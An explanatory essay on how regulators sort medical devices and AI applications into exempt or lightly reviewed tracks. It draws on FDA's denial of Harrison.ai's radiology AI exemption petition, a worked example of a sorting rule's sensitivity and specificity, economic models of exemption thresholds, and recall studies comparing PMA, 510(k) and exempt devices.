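# How reliably regulators can sort AI applications into low-risk exemption tracks

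## How device regulators and AI laws set up lighter tracks

Governments usually regulate risky products by sorting them into categories, which determine how closely a regulator reviews each product. In the most dangerous categories, a regulator must examine evidence about a product before it can be sold, while products in milder categories get a shorter check or none. An exemption track is a rule that frees every product in a stated category from review before sale, or from the duties that a law attaches to high-risk products. Because no official looks at the individual product before people use it, the rule depends on how well the category is defined.

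Regulators have sorted medical devices into lighter and heavier review tracks for half a century, and those devices now include AI software. One example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms so that a radiologist can look again. Until January 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put it in the highest risk class, which gets the fullest review. The agency then moved it to the middle class, which gets a lighter review, in an order titled *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). A year later, FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* to end review for this software and 83 other types of device. HHS and FDA withdrew the proposal three months later, under a new administration, in an FDA notice of the same title (2021).

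Exemption came up again on October 22, 2025, when FDA received a petition to partially exempt radiology AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* identifies the petitioner as Harrison.ai and lists the four types of software covered: image analyzers (including the mammography software), programs that help diagnose suspected cancers, programs that flag urgent scans, and programs that combine detection with diagnosis. All six of FDA's product codes for these types had been on the 2021 HHS list. The petition would have let a maker that already held a clearance for one such product sell later ones without review if it had a plan to monitor them after release. FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Within about six years, officials had applied both the fullest review and a lighter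 one to the same kind of software, and had twice considered requiring no review.

### Classes and pathways in the US device system

Under US law, a device is nearly any article for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. FDA regulates more than 190,000 devices, from bandages to pacemakers, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), an overview for the US Congress. The agency sorts them into over 1,700 generic types, uses three-letter product codes to tell types apart, and assigns each type, rather than each device, to one of three classes that Congress created in 1976.

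What distinguishes the classes is the amount of control that FDA thinks necessary. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* sets them out:

- Class I covers low-risk types such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors. Only general controls apply: the maker registers with FDA, follows manufacturing rules, labels the product honestly and reports problems.
- Class II covers moderate-risk types such as powered wheelchairs. General controls do not suffice, so FDA adds special controls written for the type, for example a performance standard, a patient registry or required test data.
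- Class III covers high-risk types such as implantable pacemakers. On top of the general controls, these need premarket approval (PMA).

A device's class depends on both its risk and how much regulators know about it. The FDA can put a type of device in class II only if it has enough information to write special controls. A new type with no equivalent on the market automatically starts in class III, even if it is harmless.

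PMA is the fullest review. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, which generally takes a clinical trial (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*). Few devices go through it. By Sarata's figures, 82% of the devices that FDA let onto the market after review in 2017 came through 510(k) clearance, a lighter process named after a section of the statute.

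Under 510(k), the maker notifies FDA at least 90 days before sale and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either share the predicate's technological characteristics or, if it differs, raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and come with data showing that it performs comparably. Bench tests are often enough. If FDA agrees, the new device enters the same class as its predicate and can become a predicate for later devices.

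A new device that is not very dangerous has no predicate, and a PMA would be out of proportion to its risk. Congress created De Novo classification for such devices in 1997. The maker proposes class I or II and, for class II, drafts the special controls. FDA has 120 days to decide. A successful request creates a new device type, and later makers can use the first product as a predicate. Sarata points to the role of this pathway for medical software, which often has no similar older device.

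The 510(k) pathway is expedited, but FDA staff still read the file, so it is not an exemption, though writers on AI policy sometimes speak of it as one. When FDA refused the Harrison.ai petition, it gave the example of one product code in this family of radiology software. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission under that code that it eventually cleared. Carey reports that the reasons each time included faults in the performance tests or their results, and that many of the makers already held a clearance for similar software. FDA was defending its own work and chose the example, and a hold does not prove that the product would have hurt anyone. But reviewers did find gaps in the evidence that no reviewer would have pointed out if the makers had been exempt.

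### Exempt types, and what their makers still owe

Most class I device types and some class II types need no 510(k). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires FDA to look for more types to exempt at least every five years. FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* lists 66 class I and 336 class II product codes exempted in the first round, through two notices in 2017. Six later notices added only 27 codes, most recently 14 for laboratory toxicology tests in October 2026. The list leaves out exemptions that companies won by petition. FDA weighs four factors when choosing class II types to exempt, including whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt someone.

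An exemption covers only devices whose features already exist within the device type or are reasonably foreseeable, and FDA can narrow it further. The agency did so in a February proposal to exempt 24 more class II types (Federal Register, 2026). Electronic stethoscopes would be exempt only if they had no algorithms and no diagnostic outputs such as murmur detection. Powered breast pumps would qualify only without a wireless connection or a mobile app, and containers for used needles only without software. For these products, FDA proposed to exempt the simple version and keep reviewing the software-driven one, with a separate product code for each to keep them distinct.

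The maker of an exempt device escapes one duty, the submission before sale. FDA put this plainly in 2021: the other requirements stay in force unless a regulation lifts them explicitly, and the agency counts on them when it grants the exemption. So the maker still has to:

- register its factory with FDA each year and list the devices it makes there;
- run a quality system covering manufacture, unless the rules for that type waive it (on February 2, 2026 FDA replaced the old rule on this with its Quality Management System Regulation);
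- report adverse events, and report when it corrects a device or removes it from the market.

FDA can ban a device or order a recall, repair or refund. An exempt bandage has an identifiable maker, a product code and a place in the reporting system, even though nobody at FDA ever reviewed it. But the Cures Act removed certain clinical support and health administration software from the definition of a device, so device law, including its reporting duties, does not apply to that software.

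### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls are one of two kinds of record that show how a device type fared after sale. They include corrections, such as software updates, as well as removals. FDA grades each recall by the severity of the potential harm, from Class I, where serious harm or death is likely, to Class III, the mildest. Device classes are numbered in the opposite direction, with class I the lowest risk, so a class II device can undergo a Class I recall. Researchers often count Class I recalls separately as the measure of serious failure.

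The other record is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), FDA's public database of reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions linked to devices. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals are required to report, while doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily. FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, which hold about 2.9 million device records for 2025, up from some 300,000 for 2010. In March 2026 FDA launched a successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to move the MAUDE data into it by the end of May. Research papers still use the name MAUDE.

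Reports to MAUDE can alert FDA to a problem, but they cannot show how often problems occur. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to compare devices or track one device over time. Many events go unreported, the device may not have been confirmed as the cause of the harm, and the database does not record how many people used the device without trouble. Counts can also be too high, because an event reported by a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient appears four times.

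Research on recalls has a different gap. Most of it compares devices approved through PMA with those cleared through 510(k), and both groups were reviewed. Dubin and colleagues, for instance, drew their devices from FDA's databases of clearances and approvals, which don't list products sold under an exemption. Any conclusion about exempt devices must therefore be inferred from such studies, and the inference could go either way. Exempt types may fail less often, since FDA picked them for being simple and familiar, or their failures may be noticed less often because fewer people are watching.

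### Why regulators want lighter tracks

The oldest argument for lighter tracks is that regulators have limited staff. According to HHS, when Congress widened FDA's power to exempt devices in 1997, it wanted the agency to spend "limited premarket review resources on potentially risky and technologically advanced devices". The other argument is that review costs makers money, delays useful products for patients, and shields companies already on the market from new competitors, who must pay to enter.

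Figures exist for both arguments, though none is recent. HHS took the staff hours from a 1996 Supreme Court decision and the company costs from a 2010 survey of over 200 device firms by Josh Makower, Aabed Meer and Lyn Denend. The fees come from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

| | PMA | 510(k) clearance | Exempt type | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA staff time per submission | 1,200 hours | 20 hours | none | mid-1990s |
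| Time to a decision | 54 months from first contact | 10 months from first filing | none | 2010 |
| Company's cost from concept to market | $94 million | $31 million | no figure | 2010 |
| Part of that cost linked to FDA | $75 million | $24 million | no figure | 2010 |
| FDA application fee | $250,895 | $5,018 | none | 2015 |

FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, by Carey's count. Reviewing them would occupy about three full-time reviewers for a year at 20 hours each, the 510(k) figure, and about 170 at 1,200 hours each, the PMA figure. Actual review times today are surely different, and 20 hours looks very low for an AI product with a test dataset to check. Still, the gap is wide enough that nobody proposes a PMA for every device.

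The survey figures deserve more suspicion. The respondents were mostly firms with innovative products that needed clinical data, as the survey report acknowledged. The head of FDA's device center criticized the survey's methods before a House subcommittee in 2011, mainly over a comparison with Europe, and said FDA does not track what companies spend. HHS, which was arguing for exemptions, acknowledged that the survey's cost estimates might be ten times too high. Even then, FDA-related spending would be $2.4 million per 510(k) product, including about $400,000 for the clearance itself. A 2014 report for HHS put the cost of preparing and submitting a 510(k) at only $100,000, excluding any clinical study.

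The 510(k) column is the relevant one for exemptions. FDA can exempt only device types in classes I and II, so an exemption removes the need for a 510(k), not a PMA. This saving is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, and none of these numbers measures the harm that the reviews prevented.

### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same kind of sorting to AI in general. Its heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, fall on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under other EU safety laws, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. The Act also has an exemption track for listed uses. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes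 that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. FDA, by contrast, makes the decision itself, exempting whole types of device in advance and first asking for public comment on class II types.

Both laws sort products largely by intended purpose, the use that the provider states (US device law says "intended use"). This causes little trouble with a bandage, which can't do much beyond what its label says. It causes more trouble with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which developers build into many different products. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) made a related point in criticizing the Harrison.ai petition. It argued that modern foundation models handle a broad range of tasks with very little task-specific training, and that the exemption would have admitted entirely new products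 built on them, not just small changes to familiar ones.

Companies often sell such a model as a wrapped application, a product that presents the model through an interface and instructions meant for one narrow task. Suppose a firm offers a tool that rewrites radiology reports in plain language for patients. It pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model, instructs the model only to rewrite reports, and gives patients a single text box. The stated purpose is close to clerical, but the model can also suggest a diagnosis or comment on a drug dose, and whether it does so when a patient asks depends on how reliably it follows the instructions. An older program that swapped medical terms for everyday words from a fixed dictionary could do neither. The two products have the same intended purpose, so a category defined only by purpose would put them on the same track.

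## What it means for a category to misclassify risk

A regulator who puts the dictionary program and the language-model tool on the same track has probably misplaced one of them. If both are exempt, the language-model tool may be a false exemption, meaning a product that was exempted although review would have prevented serious harm. If both are reviewed, the dictionary program may be undergoing needless review, meaning review that prevents no harm.

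Both definitions depend on what a review would have changed, which is harder to establish than whether a product is dangerous or whether it failed. A product can be dangerous without ever causing harm. A pacemaker can kill its wearer by stopping, but a well-made one may run for years without trouble. When products do fail, many of the failures have causes that no reviewer could have found in a file. If a sealing machine breaks a year after launch and unsterile bandages reach hospitals, reading a submission about the bandage would not have helped.

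Suppose a company sells a program that measures tumors on scans, having tested it only on images from one brand of scanner. The program then mismeasures tumors at a hospital that uses another brand. A reviewer who asked which scanners the test covered would have spotted the gap, so exempting the program from review before sale was a mistake. If the errors had instead come from a scanner update two years after release, they would have been just as dangerous, but that review would probably not have prevented them.

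Review can also prevent harm when the reviewer rejects nothing, because a maker who knows that FDA staff will read the test results may run better tests. Needless review is therefore difficult to identify, since a file may be free of faults only because the maker expected someone to read it. Researchers can look up a device's risk class and recalls, but they have to infer what review would have prevented.

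### Sensitivity and specificity of a sorting rule

Doctors judge screening tests by their sensitivity and specificity, and both measures apply to a sorting rule. Sensitivity is the share of products needing review that the rule sends to review. Specificity is the share of products not needing review that the rule sends to the exempt track.

In a hypothetical year, developers release 1,000 AI applications. Of these, 900 are type A, and 1% of them (9) are harmful, meaning they would cause serious harm that a review would prevent. The other 100 are type B, and 10% of them (10) are harmful. The regulator exempts type A and reviews type B.

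On average this is right. Type A applications are a tenth as likely to be harmful, and 99% of the exempt applications are correctly exempted. Yet 9 of the 19 harmful applications go unreviewed, so the rule has a sensitivity of only 53% (10 of 19) and a specificity of 91% (891 of 981). The low-risk category contains nearly half of the harmful applications because it is nine times as large.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a rule. Exempting type A puts 901 of the 1,000 applications on the right track. Exempting all 1,000 would raise that to 981, but it would also exempt every harmful application.

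Exempting type A may still be the right choice. The regulator would have to review 900 type A applications to stop the 9 harmful ones, which is 100 reviews for each one stopped, compared with 10 in type B. If each submission costs the maker $100,000, the estimate for a 510(k) in the 2014 report for HHS, stopping one harmful type A application costs $10 million. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how many people the application would hurt. That number could vary enormously between software products, because a company can distribute software to millions of users at little extra cost.

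### Mixed categories, and makers who choose their own

The 1% figure for type A is an average, and the rate may vary considerably within the type. Suppose 800 of the 900 applications follow fixed rules and include 2 harmful ones, while the other 100 run on a general-purpose model and include 7. The model-based applications are then nearly as risky as type B, but they are exempt because the rule-based ones lower the average. If the regulator also reviewed those 100, it would catch 17 of the 19 harmful applications with 200 reviews in total.

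FDA's February proposal splits device types. For example, it would exempt only the manual version of the uterine tenaculum, an instrument for gripping the cervix. The agency writes in the Federal Register that powered versions have a more complex design that carries additional risks.

Sorting AI applications by risk requires a feature that officials can observe and that predicts harm. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang 2024) studies a related problem in economic theory, in which units of a good do different amounts of harm and the government can tax the good but not the harm. Kang shows that the efficiency loss from any such tax equals a measure of distance (the Bregman divergence) between what people consume under the tax and what they would consume in the ideal case. The tax with the smallest loss can then be found by regression. A device category is a similar proxy for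 something that officials cannot target directly. If its defining feature predicts harm poorly, the category will misclassify risk however carefully it is worded.

Harrison.ai's petition relied on the maker's earlier clearance, but FDA did not accept that clearance as a predictor. According to Carey, the agency replied that a clearance may not show that the maker is proficient even in the methods used for the cleared device, let alone those a later product would need.

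More harmful applications escape review if makers can choose their category. Suppose the makers of 50 type B applications describe them as type A. If the 50 are typical of type B, 5 are harmful, and 14 of the 19 harmful applications escape. But makers who expect trouble in review have the most reason to avoid it. If the 50 include 8 of the 10 harmful type B applications, 17 of the 19 escape.

| Rule | Reviews | Harmful applications that escape | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful share of exempt track |
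|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 of 19 | 100% | 0% | none exempt |
| Exempt only the rule-based part of type A | 200 | 2 of 19 | 89% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Exempt type A | 100 | 9 of 19 | 53% | 91% | 1.0% |
| Exempt type A, and 50 typical type B applications switch | 50 | 14 of 19 | 26% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Exempt type A, and 50 type B applications switch, 8 of them harmful | 50 | 17 of 19 | 11% | 95% | 1.8% |
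| Exempt everything | 0 | 19 of 19 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% |

A regulator who monitored only the exempt track would see the harmful share rise only from 1.0% to 1.8%, and could easily miss that the sorting had almost stopped working.

This worry came up in comments on the Harrison.ai petition, including the American College of Radiology's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2026). The college, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, pointed out that eligibility would depend on whether makers picked the right product code for their own software. Its members expected most makers to act in good faith but feared "strategically flexible interpretations" by others. They also thought that companies new to FDA rules or to radiology might choose the wrong code by mistake, which produces the same false exemption as choosing it deliberately.

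### FDA's four factors, tried on an AI product

FDA has its own test for whether a class II type belongs in the exempt track. The agency set out four factors in January 1998, when it exempted 62 types at once, and repeated them a month later in FDA's *Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998). In paraphrase, they are:

1. The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks inherent in its design or materials.
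2. The characteristics that it needs in order to work safely and effectively are well established.
3. Users will readily detect a change that could affect safety or effectiveness before it does harm, by looking at the device or by routine testing. Failing that, the change would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
4. Changes to the device are unlikely to alter its classification.

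FDA has used the same factors ever since. HHS ignored them in its 2021 proposal, which HHS and FDA gave as one reason for withdrawing the proposal. Mammography software is a good test case because FDA has explained in some detail why it should stay in review.

A new kind of product can meet the history factor simply because it is new. FDA considers the frequency, persistence, cause and seriousness of a device type's inherent risks, and all four take years of use to become clear. Mammography software has that record, but a tool built on a general-purpose model released last spring does not. If its maker switches to a newer model next spring, any record the tool has built up will be for a different system.

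**Well-established characteristics.** FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (June 2025) exempted certain clinical electronic thermometers. What a thermometer has to do is fairly clear, and anyone can check it against a known temperature. RSNA argued that diagnostic AI is different because its performance depends on the training data, the patients, the type of scan, how common the disease is and how the clinic works. A model that finds breast tumors well may find lung nodules badly. FDA similarly said that a company that knows how to assemble a representative set of test images and establish the correct answers for one use may not know how to do so for another. The necessary characteristics could become well established in time for one narrow task with an agreed test, but that is much harder to imagine for a whole product code.

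The most difficult factor for AI to meet is that users can detect changes in a product. FDA's 1998 example is a laboratory reagent. The laboratory runs it on one known positive sample and one known negative sample, so staff find out if it has gone bad before they report a patient's result. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists could likewise detect changes in its software by examining the images that accompany the output or by routine testing.

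FDA disagreed. For an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software was right until after it has contributed to a misdiagnosis. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, the physician often needs a biopsy to tell whether it is a false alarm. A missed tumor is harder to notice, because the software is there to catch what the radiologist overlooks, and if both miss a tumor, there is no mark on the screen to check.

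A fall in performance can also be too small to notice at any one clinic. Software might mark 90% of cancers before an update and 80% after it. A clinic that screens 2,000 women a year, 10 of whom have cancer, would then expect the software to mark 8 cancers instead of 9. Across a thousand such clinics, 1,000 more cancers would go unmarked each year.

Routine testing could work better than checking by eye. A hospital could keep a fixed set of scans with confirmed diagnoses and run them through the software after every update, much as the laboratory runs its known samples. But the American College of Radiology says practices receive no dedicated payment for such tests, and that most, particularly small ones, would have to rely on the maker's assurances.

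The factor also covers changes that would not materially increase the risk. Many changes to the tool that rewrites radiology reports would qualify, such as giving it a friendlier tone. A change that made it drop the word "no" from "no sign of cancer" would not qualify, and patients who use the tool because they can't understand the original report would struggle to catch the error.

Under the limits in FDA's 1998 guidance, a device loses its exemption if its intended use differs from that of others of its type, or if it works by a fundamentally different technology. A surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade needs a 510(k). So does a device for laypeople if the existing ones are for professionals. Such a change usually requires a new design in hardware, but a software update can turn a program that marks suspicious spots into one that scores how likely each spot is to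 be cancer. FDA treats those as separate tasks that need different tests. With a general-purpose model, the maker may only have to rewrite the instructions to make such a change. The limits still apply, but the maker has to notice that its product has crossed one, because FDA isn't reviewing a submission.

The mammography software therefore does poorly on detectability, and its performance on two of the other factors is questionable. Some AI products might still qualify for exemption, because FDA's guidance allows the agency to exempt a device type on the condition that each device passes certain tests. A program with a fixed algorithm, one narrow task and a required test on known cases after each update would be much more like the reagent than like the software in Harrison.ai's petition.

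### Category rules, individual judgment and thresholds

One remedy for categories that lump unlike products together is to judge each product separately. AdvaMed, the device industry's largest trade association, argues for something close to this in *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (2026), its comment on the February proposal. In 1998 FDA barred whole categories of diagnostic test from exemption, including tests used near the patient and tests for managing diabetes. AdvaMed says these bars cause needless review because they reflect the agency's understanding of risk from nearly thirty years ago, and that automation and built-in quality checks have since made bedside tests as accurate as laboratory ones. It wants FDA to weigh the intended use and technology of particular devices instead.

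In the same comment, AdvaMed opposes one of FDA's proposed exemptions as too generous. FDA would exempt inflatable sleeves that squeeze the legs or feet to prevent blood clots, provided they operate between 20 and 120 mmHg. But AdvaMed cites literature suggesting that the foot often needs 130 mmHg or more, so a maker could qualify for the exemption by selling a foot sleeve too weak to work. AdvaMed's members have a commercial interest in both positions, since review delays their own new tests and keeps cheap sleeves off the market. Its point about pressure is still a good one, and it shows how a limit meant to keep the exempt category safe can lead makers to design worse products.

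Judging exemptions case by case requires a well-informed regulator. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues, in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, model a regulator who may excuse particular polluters from a rule. Where the rule is otherwise inflexible, such exemptions can raise social welfare and may even reduce pollution, because the cleanup shifts to firms that can do it more cheaply. But this result assumes a regulator who is unconstrained, fully informed and benevolent, and information about devices is scarce. To decide whether one AI application deserves an exemption, FDA would have to learn much of what it learns in a 510(k) review, which would eliminate most of the saving that justified the exemption.

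Harrison.ai's proposal avoided that drawback by letting the maker assess the risk of each device and decide what monitoring was proportionate. FDA objected that it would have no mechanism for evaluating the monitoring plans. The petition process also favors exemption when the agency is short of staff, because a petition counts as granted if FDA fails to respond within 180 days. FDA noted this rule in the Federal Register when it asked for comments on Harrison.ai's petition.

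Economists have studied where to set an exemption threshold mostly for small firms and small polluters. *Optimal coverage of an emission tax*, by De Cara, Henry and Jayet, describes the basic trade-off. A tax that covers more emitters cuts pollution more cheaply, but exempting the small ones saves the cost of monitoring and verifying them. On this view, a regulator lowers the threshold until the gain from covering more firms no longer exceeds the cost of checking them.

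Firms respond to the threshold, however, which complicates the calculation. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models firms that differ in efficiency. Every unit they make does some harm, but less if the firm is regulated, and regulation applies only above a certain level of output. The most efficient firms produce more than that and accept regulation, while a middle group holds its output exactly at the exempt level. If the regulator raises the threshold, some regulated firms shrink to qualify. Each unit they make then does more harm, but they make fewer units, so total harm may rise or fall. Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher threshold, because those costs also discourage harmful output. In some cases the best policy is to exempt nobody, however expensive compliance is. The model assumes that every unit does harm, so this result fits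 pollution better than thermometers.

Firms do cluster near exemption thresholds, as Kaplow predicts. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, finds that 40% of firms qualify for exemption from California's carbon market and that many have emissions close to the threshold, which suggests that they adjusted their emissions to stay exempt. Kaplow also cites research that found that some firms stayed small to avoid stricter reporting rules under US securities law, and that their reports were of lower quality than those of slightly larger firms.

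This theory probably understates the problem for AI products. A firm that avoids regulation by staying below an emissions threshold has to emit less, which limits the damage. A software company that qualifies for an exemption by rewording its product's intended purpose gives up very little, because it can sell the same program to as many customers as before.

### The argument for distrusting AI exemptions

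Critics of exemption tracks for AI can put their case in five premises:

1. Light tracks contain much of the serious harm that regulated products do, even if each product in them is unlikely to do any.
2. Review before sale would have prevented some of that harm.
3. Once a product is on sale, regulators cannot see the harm in time to stop it.
4. AI applications resemble medical devices in these respects.
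5. Makers can steer AI products into the light track, so it will contain more harm than regulators expected when they drew the line.

They conclude that regulators should not rely on broad low-risk categories to exempt AI applications.

The worked example shows that a low-risk category can contain much of the harm, but recall records are needed to tell whether real categories do. Even a very high recall rate would not show that a category misclassifies risk unless review could have prevented the harm, because harm that no reviewer could have foreseen does not justify review. FDA often puts radiology software on hold over faulty tests, which gives some support to the claim that review can prevent harm, though this software is lightly reviewed rather than exempt.

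Someone who accepts all this could still favor light tracks if regulators can catch bad products quickly after release. The American College of Radiology's members feared that a large increase in exempt software would exceed FDA's capacity to find and correct problems promptly. The comparison with devices may overstate the risk, because much AI software cannot injure anyone as directly as a faulty pacemaker can, or understate it, because an error in one widely used model can appear in many products at once. Steering makes every other problem worse, but the argument could succeed without it, since type A let 9 harmful applications through before any maker had switched.

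An exemption could still be worth having even if all five premises are true, because none of them accounts for the cost of review. If it takes 100 reviews of type A applications to stop one harmful application, a regulator might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. The premises support narrower exemptions, such as one for only the rule-based part of type A, more than they support abolishing exemptions.

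## Recall rates of fully reviewed, lightly reviewed and exempt devices

From 2005 through 2009, most of FDA's high-risk recalls, its most serious class, involved devices that had reached the market through the lighter 510(k) review. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, checked how each recalled device had come to market. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) devices with premarket approval, and 8 (7%) exempt devices. The other four involved counterfeits and similar products that had bypassed FDA. Heart devices were the largest group, with 35 recalls, 23 of them for devices cleared through 510(k).

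FDA spokeswoman Karen Riley called the result "not surprising", since most products go through 510(k). Diana Zuckerman, the lead author, replied that no 510(k) device should have a high-risk recall, because the quicker review is meant for devices of low or moderate risk. Claims Journal (2011) reported both remarks.

Riley discussed how often cleared devices fail, while Zuckerman (2011) discussed the consequences. *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*, testimony to a Senate committee that April, gives the examples of a defibrillator that does not work, an implant that breaks inside the body and a diagnostic test that gives wrong results. On this view, FDA can predict such failures when it chooses a device's class, so a Class I recall of a moderate-risk device usually means that the agency chose the wrong class.

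Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the same hearing that this confuses two kinds of classification. Hall (2011), *A Delicate Balance*, gives the example of a tongue depressor, an exempt device that nobody thinks needs a clinical trial. If tampering or a manufacturing problem contaminated a batch with deadly bacteria, FDA would grade the recall as Class I, but the device would still belong in the exempt track. Each witness chose an example that favored their own argument. A review might have caught the defibrillator's fault but could not have caught the tongue depressor's contamination, so the dispute depends on which kind of fault is more common.

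### Recalls as a share of devices

Hall found 118 separate Class I recalls in the same five years: 95 of 510(k) devices, 16 of PMA devices, and 7 of devices the testimony lists as "Class I or unknown" (here Class I refers to the device's risk class, not the type of recall). Hall's count differs from Zuckerman's partly because Hall searched several FDA databases, while Zuckerman and colleagues used only the agency's official list.

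Hall also estimated the share of 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall. Excluding six counterfeit or sham products from the 95 left 89. Makers had filed 39,747 submissions from 2000 through 2009, and Hall used half of that, 19,873, as the five-year total. The result was 0.45%, or about one Class I recall for every 223 submissions.

The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, a private foundation, funded Hall's research and, according to Hall, allowed complete academic freedom. Hall also worked part-time for a law firm whose clients included a national 510(k) coalition, and ran a four-person company developing heart-rhythm technology. Zuckerman's think tank accepted no money from device companies, but Zuckerman's family held stock in Johnson & Johnson, which makes devices.

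Zuckerman objected that Hall's denominator was too large, because FDA does not clear every submission and some cleared devices never go on sale. Many faults also take years to appear. In February 2010, just after the study period, Arrow International recalled more than 70 million intravenous tubing sets and arterial catheters, including lots that dated back to 2000.

Both objections were correct. Dubin and colleagues later counted only cleared devices, followed them for at least two years, and found that 0.8% had a Class I recall. Hall's figure was therefore probably too low by nearly half, but the true rate is still below 1%.

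### Following devices over time

Dubin and colleagues tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or approved through an original PMA from 2008 through 2017.

| | PMA | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Devices with any recall | 84 (27.1%) | 3,012 (10.7%) |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |
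| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 32.0% | 12.6% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 5.8% | 0.9% |

Because the devices had been on sale for different lengths of time, the researchers compared hazards, the rates at which devices that have not yet had a recall get their first one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, PMA devices had 2.74 times the hazard of any recall (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44) and 7.30 times the hazard of a Class I recall (4.39 to 12.13).

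The same data reproduce Zuckerman's result. Of the 232 devices with a Class I recall, 216 (93%) had come through 510(k). The hypothetical type A and type B applications showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

Some earlier researchers also calculated rates and found that 510(k) devices were 2 to nearly 12 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues attribute these results to the studies' methods. Most earlier studies ignored how long each device had been on sale, even though recalls can come years after a device reaches the market. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, found that 98.4% of 510(k) clearances were free of recall after one year and 91.5% after six. About half of the 510(k) recalls from 2003 through 2009 involved products cleared before 2003.

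PMA supplements distort the comparison more. A company that changes the design, label or approved uses of a PMA device files a supplement to the original approval. For a significant change to a 510(k) device, it has to file a new 510(k), which counts as another device. One earlier study reported nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, of which 0.45% had a Class I recall. Dubin and colleagues found only 310 PMA devices in ten years and suspect that the earlier figure included supplements.

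Their own solution, which follows FDA's practice, has the opposite bias. They left supplements out of the device count, but FDA's database lists a recall under the original approval even when a supplement introduced the fault, as happened with the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a Medtronic defibrillator to the heart. The recall rate for PMA devices therefore includes recalls caused by later versions, even though those versions are not counted in the denominator.

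The effect could be large enough to reverse the result. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices approved from 2008 through 2019 and their 10,766 supplements, about 29 per device. If the 310 devices in the earlier study had supplements at the same rate, and each supplement counted as a separate device, only about 0.2% of PMA devices would have had a Class I recall, compared with 0.8% of 510(k) devices. That calculation overcorrects, because many supplements are for small changes that would not have needed a new 510(k). Counting only the major supplements would be fairer and would shrink the ratio of 7.30 by an unknown amount.

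Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues mention that FDA graded the recall of a DePuy metal-on-metal hip implant only Class II, though the implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared the same year, whose recall was Class I. Zuckerman reports 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants from 2005 through 2009. FDA graded none Class I, although a patient with a faulty hip often needs a second operation. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilization implant, without a formal recall, so it would not appear in these studies.

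How risky a specialty looks can also depend on whether a regulator counts all recalls or only the serious ones. Radiology, the specialty of the Harrison.ai petition, had the highest recall rate of any large specialty in Dubin and colleagues' data, at 16.1% of its devices, compared with 10.7% in orthopedics. But only 6 of its 3,577 devices had a Class I recall, compared with 42 of 1,201 in anesthesia, which is about 20 times radiology's rate.

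### Whether review could have caught the faults

Hall assigned each of the 118 recalls one of 13 causes, then separated the causes that a review before sale could at least theoretically have uncovered, such as a bad design, from those that arose later, such as a manufacturing mistake. The first group had 51 recalls and the second had 61. The other six involved counterfeit or sham products. On this classification, just over half of the recalls of genuine products had causes that no review before sale could have uncovered.

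Hall also judged that fewer than 9% of the recalls involved undiscovered clinical risks, and concluded that more clinical testing would not meaningfully reduce Class I recalls. Zuckerman thought that trials would often catch errors in design and even in manufacturing, and said that a study of accuracy would have prevented Abbott's 2010 recall of 359 million glucose test strips. PMA, unlike 510(k), also includes a factory inspection before approval, so a fuller review could catch some manufacturing faults. Hall decided the cause of every recall alone. A blind recheck of 10% of the cases matched perfectly, but Hall did the recheck too, so it shows only that the coding was consistent.

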